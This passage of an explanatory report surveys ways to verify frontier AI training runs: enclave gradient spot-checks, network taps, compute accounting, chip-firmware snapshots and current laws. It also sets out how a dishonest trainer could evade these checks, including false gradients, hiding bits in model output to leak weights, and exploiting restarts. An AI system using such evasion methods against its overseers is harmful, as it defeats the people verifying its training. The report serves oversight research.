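3. The enclave secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute this gradient. It does the recomputation in the background.
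4. The enclave releases the random seed for the noise, and both sides apply the same update. The GPU learns the seed only now, so it couldn't have chosen a gradient that cancels the noise.

After the last step, the enclave signs a certificate for the final weights once all its checks have passed. Because the enclave applies every update itself, the trainer can't add extra steps between checkpoints.

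A trainer could still use a hidden run to train a second copy without noise, then send false gradients that pull the official model towards that copy. When Ge and colleagues simulated this with 50 false steps, the model improved by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. With a 10% chance of catching each false step, the enclave would miss all 50 with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

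One false gradient, as in the test case, would go undetected nine times out of ten. Even a few false steps can do harm. In the team's worst-case calculation, the privacy loss could grow hundreds of times larger if the false steps all target one person.

#### A ledger for rounding errors

The enclave's processor rounds differently from the GPU, so the check needs a tolerance. To keep the trainer from using all of it again at every check, Ge and colleagues limit the total. At each checked step, the enclave computes

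z = ‖g_GPU − g_enclave‖ / C

and, if z is small, adds it to a ledger. Once the ledger passes a fixed limit, the enclave stops the run. If z is unusually large, the enclave repeats the calculation in 64-bit numbers. It stops the run if the difference is still too large, and otherwise adds one to a count of doubtful steps, which has its own limit.

Suppose the ledger's limit is 0.05 and the trainer shifts every gradient by 0.001 of C, the largest gradient length allowed. The ledger reaches its limit after 50 checked steps, or about 500 steps in total if 10% are checked. By then the shifts add up to at most 0.5 of C.

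The real limits are looser. For the two families of language model tested, the trainer has at most a 5% chance of getting deviation worth more than 5.48 full-length gradients through the tolerance in one family, or 9.50 in the other. Rounding error from honest training also adds to the ledger, so longer runs need higher limits, which give a dishonest trainer more room to deviate.

On the language tasks, the system made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than the same private training without checks. Running everything inside the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Recomputing a tenth of the steps therefore takes 80% to 90% of the enclave's time, so its 64 virtual processors can barely keep up with one GPU. When Ge and colleagues raised the checking rate to 15%, the slowdown reached 30% on one task.

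A server with eight GPUs would need roughly eight times as much enclave computation, and more if its GPUs were faster than the one in the tests. The language models were small, and the team fine-tuned them with LoRA, which keeps the gradients short. The ledger improves on a renewable tolerance, but these tests don't show that the arrangement would work for a large distributed run.

### Taps on the cables

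A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, a passive splitter can divert 5% or 10% of the light to a device that hashes the data and records the time. The auditor receives the hashes, and the trainer keeps the data. The auditor later selects some hashes, and the trainer has to produce the matching data and identify the recorded job that sent it.

Traffic that belongs to no recorded job is evidence that some work went unrecorded. Replaying recorded steps cannot provide this evidence. If an undeclared run produces 1% of the traffic, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it.

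The easiest place for a tap is the edge of the data centre. A company gains little from a hidden run if it can't get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all outside traffic must pass. The gateway hashes the contents, overwrites parts of each packet's header where the trainer could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.

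The gateway can't remove messages hidden in the output of a language model. If replay allows a tolerance, the trainer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would remove most of this capacity, but it would still be almost impossible to stop the trainer from leaking the three bits needed to identify the best of eight data mixtures.

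Taps inside the data centre can provide more direct evidence of training, but the traffic is much heavier. The costs below are Cankaya's estimates as shares of the cost of the data centre:

| Link | Typical training traffic | What a tap can record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to outside world | code, finished models | everything | under 0.01% |
| Servers to storage | training data, checkpoints | hashes of everything | about 0.3–0.75% |
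| Between large groups of servers | summed gradients | random samples | about 0.2% |
| Between servers in one group | gradients, values passed between layers | random samples, often after replacing optical parts | up to 1.5% |
| Copper links inside a server or rack | the same, in greater volume | nothing without the manufacturer's help | no estimate |

The links between groups of 256 GPUs can carry about 205 terabits per second. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fibre and connecting one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to the recording device. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic. The device would store the sampled gradients themselves, because the trainer can't keep everything and may be unable to regenerate a gradient exactly.

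A sample also needs a label with its job, layer and training step. The sample may contain only a sum over all the GPUs in a server, as in the OPEN-1B run. Some racks connect 72 GPUs with copper, and Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips. A frontier training run could take place entirely inside one such pod, so no gradient would cross a tap between pods. The auditor would then have to rely on taps at the edge and on the storage links.

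Enclaves can make network taps less useful. If GPUs encrypt their traffic with keys that never leave the enclaves, the trainer can't decrypt a sample even when it wants to cooperate. An auditor who plans to use taps therefore has to arrange a way to read the traffic before the run starts.

Financial exchanges already use similar taps, though the AI versions are still designs. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, but a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second.

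### Accounting for chip-hours and power

An auditor can also compare how much work the chips could have done with how much the trainer declared:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours available − declared chip-hours

OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps took about 28 seconds each on 48 GPUs, or roughly 30,200 GPU-hours in total. If the GPUs had been available for 700 hours, they could have supplied 33,600 GPU-hours, about 3,400 more than the steps used. Repairs and restarts would explain some of the gap, but it would also be large enough for a fair amount of undeclared fine-tuning.

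The trainer could also hide work by overstating how long each step takes, so the auditor should time a few steps on the same hardware. In OPEN-1B, hashing took about 6 seconds of each 28-second step, and much of it apparently ran on the host computers. A dishonest trainer with the same software could use its idle GPUs for another job during those seconds, which add up to about 6,500 GPU-hours over the run.

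A power meter could help detect unrecorded work, since busy GPUs use much more electricity than idle ones. But it can't show which model the GPUs are training, and a trainer could claim that the declared job used the extra power. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways for outsiders to gather evidence about AI systems, including analog sensors of this general kind.

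*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests memory checks as an optional addition to taps. The auditor can fill a machine's spare memory with random data and then ask for unpredictable parts of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, that memory is not holding an undeclared model. The check requires precise timing, because the machine could otherwise fetch the random data from elsewhere.

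### Training across several data centres

When a training run spans several sites, gradients have to cross the edge of each data centre, where a network tap can record them. Traffic leaving one site should match traffic entering another. If a message leaves site A and reaches no monitored site, an unknown machine may have received it. If a message reaches site B without having left a monitored site, an undeclared worker may have contributed to the run.

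Both taps have to hash the same contents and divide the traffic at the same points. Encryption causes no trouble unless equipment between the taps decrypts and re-encrypts the data, in which case the hashes won't match.

If the two taps independently record a random 0.01% of messages each, only about one in 100 million messages will appear in both samples. The taps should either hash every message or choose messages by a shared rule that the trainer doesn't know.

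Hashing all the traffic seems feasible. In the imaginary trillion-parameter run, a site that sent one 2 TB gradient every ten seconds would have to hash 1.6 terabits per second. Cankaya assumes that one mid-range programmable chip can hash 400 gigabits per second, so four chips at each end would be enough. If the sites synchronised only once every 100 steps, the average traffic would fall to 16 gigabits per second.

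Nobody has to keep the gradients to match their hashes, but checking how the sites produced the gradients requires the data or an exact replay. Two monitored sites could exchange gradients for an undeclared model, and all their hashes would match.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

| Method | Whom or what the auditor trusts | How a hidden run could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves | the chip maker, and the physical security of the machines | run on chips outside the attested system |
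| Network taps | the installer, and inspectors who look for bypass cables | stay within links that have no tap |
| Chip-hours and power | the inventory of chips, the meters and the stated speed of each job | use unlisted chips or hide inside slow steps |

An enclave may be the simplest choice for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA or AMD. But a government might not trust a foreign chip maker, or even a domestic one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single method of checking chip production is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

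Their gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter gives the trainer a copy of every hash that goes to the auditor, so the trainer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The auditor can use another splitter to check that the trainer's equipment has not altered the hashes. Both sides still have to inspect the splitters and check that no other cable or radio link leaves the building.

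An auditor of a single company could sensibly start with linked checkpoints and taps on the edge and storage links, then use chip-hours to look for gaps. Enclaves would add evidence where the hardware supports them. None of these methods detects a run in a data centre unknown to the auditor, and Cankaya and colleagues say that problem is out of scope. Finding such a run depends on tracking the supply of chips, as Shavit proposes.

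## What oversight of frontier training requires

A company's own safety staff, an outside auditor and a rival state could all use a record of a frontier training run (one of the largest of its time). They need to learn different things from it, and they can demand very different amounts of access.

### Who needs which answers

| User of the record | Audit questions that matter most | What the user can demand |
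|---|---|---|
| Company's safety staff | inputs and computation, plus origin and aggregation when a fault turns up | everything, including weights, data and raw gradients |
| Outside auditor | inputs and completeness | whatever a law or contract grants |
| Rival state | completeness and origin (which chips did the work), plus inputs if the agreed rule concerns data | whatever an agreement grants, perhaps only a yes or no to each declared claim |

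Safety staff can look at anything, so they have little use for commitments or proofs. They mostly want to know why a model behaves as it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the updates strengthen whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases in its own work by November.

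Some of the proposed measures depend on good training records. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants companies to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that investigators should use ablations to look for the cause of a serious failure. These experiments remove one element to see whether the problem persists. To test worker 5's step this way, the safety team would load the recorded training state, replace the undeclared batch with the declared one and compare the resulting models. This requires checkpoints and an exact record of the data, but not a hash of each contribution.

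OpenAI does recommend a tamper-proof record of its agents' transcripts, kept in write-once storage, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring those agents takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. An overhead of a few per cent for repeatable arithmetic would be modest by comparison.

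An outside auditor can't assume that the company has shown it everything, so it needs to know whether the company trained the model on the data it declared and whether unrecorded training also shaped the model.

A rival state may care only about the size of a training run. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set compute threshold. Each side would have to establish how much compute the other's declared runs used, and that no undeclared run exceeded the threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose a coalition, led by the two countries, that would restrict the scale of training. Under either agreement, worker 5's batch would be irrelevant unless the rules also covered data.

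### What laws and commitments require now

Three American states have similar laws for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists common requirements of the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act: transparency reports, documents describing each model, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports.

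None of these duties concerns gradients, and a company could apparently fulfil them all without hashing any contributions. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process, the origin of the data and the compute used, but a written description is enough.

Compute mainly determines which models the laws cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. Frazier and Reddie (2025) object in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. They propose that regulators examine whether the training data suit the intended use. That would make it much more important to know what went into a model's training, and regulators would need some way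 to verify it.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). It also sets rules for the auditor's access, for keeping records and for publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

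The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, which requires it to publish a safety framework. The auditor would therefore probably examine training records only if the company had promised in that framework to keep them. A company that wanted to make its training auditable could start by making that promise.

The White House accord of September 2026 requires even less. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump. According to the National Law Review, it says each company should have internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no testing methods, standards for the auditors' independence or duty to publish their reports.

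Most of this oversight still depends on what companies choose to report. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and lists hard-to-falsify audit trails as one possible remedy.

OpenAI's leaders more recently suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity. Their proposal has the same weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A zero-knowledge proof of a model's score on text chosen by the auditor could help, and would not require a training record. It would not solve the other problems that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges, which are that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that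 perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### Shavit's framework and its four premises

In Shavit's 2023 framework, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. The trainer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, settings and checkpoints that led to each snapshot. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. If this works, they can find out how much compute a run used, what kinds of data went into it and what share of its steps used reinforcement learning.

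The framework depends on four premises: large runs need many chips, chips can record their work, auditors can check the records without learning secrets, and inspectors can find hidden chips.

#### Large runs need many chips

A large run leaves evidence on so many chips that inspectors need to examine only a few. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and a country with a million H100s secretly carries out a run twice that size over a year. Snapshots from the first half prove nothing, because a legal run could have produced them. The second half takes 2.9 million chip-days at an H100's full speed, or at least 7,900 chips working all year. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved one in any given month. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds incriminating evidence with a probability of about 0.0079 × 0.95 = 0.0075.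 To catch the run with a probability of 90%, inspectors need s chips, where

1 − (1 − 0.0075)^s ≥ 0.9

This gives about 305 chips over the year, or 25 a month.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. For a limit of about 10²⁵ operations and ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

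The main objection is that dangerous training runs may not stay large. The article in War on the Rocks points out that if better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, a run within the limit could produce what the limit was meant to prevent. If they need only a tenth of the compute, the limit has to fall by a factor of ten, and the number of inspections rises about tenfold. Several companies could also split a run between them, and a government could force them to. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as if they had one owner, which takes many more inspections. He also accepts that the framework can't stop people from fine-tuning a model or copying its weights once it exists.

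For the largest runs, the premise still seems sound. It gives a regulator less and less protection against any fixed capability.

#### Chips can record their work

To take a snapshot, the firmware pauses the chip, hashes the weights and stores the hash where the trainer can't alter it. The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the trainer could swap in false weights just before each one.

Having firmware record the weights requires security features that many chips already in use lack. A trainer with physical access might also defeat these features, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering. The firmware also has to find the weights in memory, but programs store them in different places. Chips of this kind also run other work, such as climate models, which has no weights to record. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips until someone finds a reliable way to recognise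 training. With that exemption, the guarantee would cover only the chips that the trainer allows inspectors to monitor.

Inspectors can also learn little about individual contributions from a snapshot. In the test case, all eight workers hold the same weights after the update, so a snapshot from any of them contains the same 0.470. Inspectors could use the snapshot to identify the run, but not the worker.

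Opinions differ on how soon such mechanisms could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), is more cautious. It describes oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary routes to verification, and stresses that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. That is a good reason not to base an agreement on chip firmware alone, when other mechanisms, such as network taps, do not depend on the chips.

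#### Auditors can check the records without learning secrets

In Shavit's design, the trainer first hands over only hashes of its transcripts. Later it loads the real data and weights into a "trusted cluster", a small set of machines with no outside connection that both sides trust. The cluster replays parts of the run and reports whether they match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement, in which a secure machine examines a random part of the evidence and reports in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

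Nobody has a proven method for the check. This problem is harder than proof-of-learning, because the trainer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret so that a forger can't prepare for them, but a trainer might reasonably suspect that the secret tests extract more information than they should.

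The War on the Rocks article raises the broader objection that more assurance tends to expose more secrets. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have distinguished a test from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

Data centres have a similar problem, since the same machines may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector checking the size of a training run might look at how the chips are connected and how busy they are, which could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power. Even a series of short reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Better AI increases this risk, because a rival can reanalyse old reports with new systems.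 If the two sides disclose less to protect themselves, more doubt about compliance remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

The article proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else. Whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

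The objection is especially strong for gradients. A raw gradient can reveal the training batch that produced it, so a state would have good reason never to show one to a rival. Sharing hashes instead avoids that problem, but verification then depends entirely on the machine that opens and checks the data.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that companies can publish more than they do now, because leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most industry-level figures on compute, data and model design. This is plausible for totals, but it doesn't extend to a detailed training record.

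Cryptographic proofs would expose the least information. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (published by Tsinghua University) that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of some computations, but even supporters of such proofs estimate that a first deployable version for frontier training is 36 months away.

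#### Inspectors can find hidden chips

Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, so Shavit proposes tracking every chip from the factory to its owner and listing it in a directory. When inspectors pick a chip from the directory, its owner has to produce it. This would expose an owner that had secretly sold some of its chips.

An ownership directory doesn't show who uses the chips, though. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 came from machines that Chinese companies used remotely. It also cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips. If chips have got past American export controls, the parties to an agreement can't assume that its directory would be complete.

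A new American rule from November 2026 addresses the renting by requiring suppliers to get a licence to sell chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s could do about 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is enough to train a substantial model but not a frontier one. ChinaTalk doubts whether the government will enforce the rule.

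Of the four premises, this one probably needs the most political cooperation, because all the countries that make and host the chips would have to take part. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. Preparation matters because chips that disappear before a directory exists are much harder to find later.

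### Counting compute by workload

A regulator might not need records of training steps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for how they use all their compute. They aim to verify a slowdown in which a company moves compute away from making its models more capable.

The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, the type of GPU, the time and the person responsible. The log also lists the code and datasets for research jobs, and whether the output of inference jobs feeds back into training. The company converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, classifies each job by whether it advances capabilities, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor then verifies the totals. In one example, work on capabilities takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

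Unlike a gradient record, these accounts cover every job, including experiments that never lead to a released model, and reveal little about how any one job works. But they can't detect a wrong batch, because processing worker 5's undeclared data takes as many GPU-hours as processing the declared data would.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that a company will use compute elsewhere or label capabilities work as something else. They think additional measures could keep the error at about 6%.

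An error of 6% is too small to hide a share's fall from 66% to 20%, but it could hide a secret training run. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000. At 40% of peak speed, those could do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than the largest published estimate for a training run.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear rules for counting compute could create loopholes in laws that depend on thresholds. The rules have to specify, for example, whether the total includes failed experiments and the compute that another model used to generate training data.

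Compute accounts therefore seem the better starting point for a regulator that wants to control the pace of development. Replays could make them more reliable. If a company logs a job as training a safety classifier, an auditor could replay a few random steps to confirm that the job matched its label. The auditor would need a hashed training state and a record of the data, but only for the selected jobs and steps.

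### From 48 GPUs to a frontier run

OPEN-1B remains the most complete public demonstration of an auditable run described so far, and it was tiny by frontier standards. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 1.61 billion weights and 400 billion tokens come to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The largest published estimate for any run is about 5 × 10²⁶, or 125,000 times as many. The table assumes that the larger run has 100,000 steps and that its GPUs reach 40% of peak speed, about what ordinary software achieved in the OPEN-1B tests on one machine:

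| | OPEN-1B | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | about 160,000 H100s for 90 days |
| Operations per step | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| One step on one H100 at 40% of peak speed | 2 minutes | 145 days |

A single step of the larger run takes more computation than the entire OPEN-1B run. Volunteers with one GPU each could not check it, and the model would not fit on their machines.

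The sampling formulas don't depend on the size of the run, so an auditor who replays 3% of the steps still has a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad steps. But replaying 3% of this run would take about 4,800 H100s for 90 days, so Shavit's trusted cluster would have to be a sizeable data centre. Separate hashes for each contribution would help much more here than in OPEN-1B. With 1,000 workers, one contribution takes about 3.5 hours of H100 time, spread over the group of GPUs that holds the model.

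The arithmetic that let people replay OPEN-1B on any hardware is too slow for frontier training. At the speed of that run, 5 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 430,000 GPUs for a year, so a frontier auditor would almost certainly need the same type of GPU as the trainer. Shavit expects companies to accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one, and the overhead of deterministic arithmetic on identical hardware is at least in that range.

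#### Reinforcement learning

OPEN-1B's data existed before the run began, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data during the run. Some workers generate answers, a grader scores them, and other workers compute gradients from the results. Shavit admits that reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent to committing to the data in advance.

Large systems often let these workers run asynchronously, so that training doesn't wait for the slowest answer. By the time an answer reaches the gradient workers, the weights have changed. Suppose the old weights gave the answer a probability of 0.20 and the current ones give it 0.30. A common correction multiplies the answer's gradient by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If worker 5 falsely reports using a version of the weights that gave the answer a probability of 0.25, the factor becomes 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and the gradient is a fifth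 too small, even though the text and the score are genuine.

The record for each answer therefore has to include the version of the weights and the random numbers used to generate it, its score and the version of the grader. It also has to show which answers went into which update, because that depends on which answers finished first. The trainer could commit to each answer before the update that uses it. OpenAI's write-once transcripts could provide part of this record if the company also linked them to the updates.

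An auditor can then recompute the gradient from the recorded answer and separately check that the old weights would have produced that answer. The second check is difficult if the model used outside tools. A website may return something different a month later, so the auditor has to rely on the website's recorded response unless the trainer kept a copy of the whole environment.

#### Experts, restarts and changes of code

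Mixture-of-experts models send each token to the sub-networks, or experts, that score highest for it. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.4999, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. One expert then loses that token's gradient and the other gains it, which creates a large mismatch in those two experts' gradients. This is another argument for exact replay. If the audit instead allows small numerical differences, the trainer could record its routing choices for the auditor to reuse, but the auditor would have to check that each disputed choice was a near tie, because otherwise the trainer could send tokens to any expert it liked.

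Restarts can split the record into branches. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If a run saves its state at step 400 and crashes at step 437, it has to repeat 37 steps. With exact arithmetic and an unchanged setup, the repeated steps give the same hashes. If the trainer removes a faulty machine or skips a batch that caused trouble, the hashes differ, and the record contains two legitimate versions of step 401. A dishonest trainer could use restarts as an excuse to try several batches and keep the result it liked best. The record should therefore include abandoned branches and a reason for each restart, and the auditor should sample from those branches too.

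Engineers also change the code during a run to fix faults or speed up an operation. Each change can alter the order of additions, which changes every later hash. The trainer has to record a hash of the software used in each stretch of the run and keep every version working, including the compiler and libraries. An auditor who relies on a tolerance may have to remeasure normal errors after each change. If the audit happens a year later, someone also needs to have kept enough of the old GPUs.
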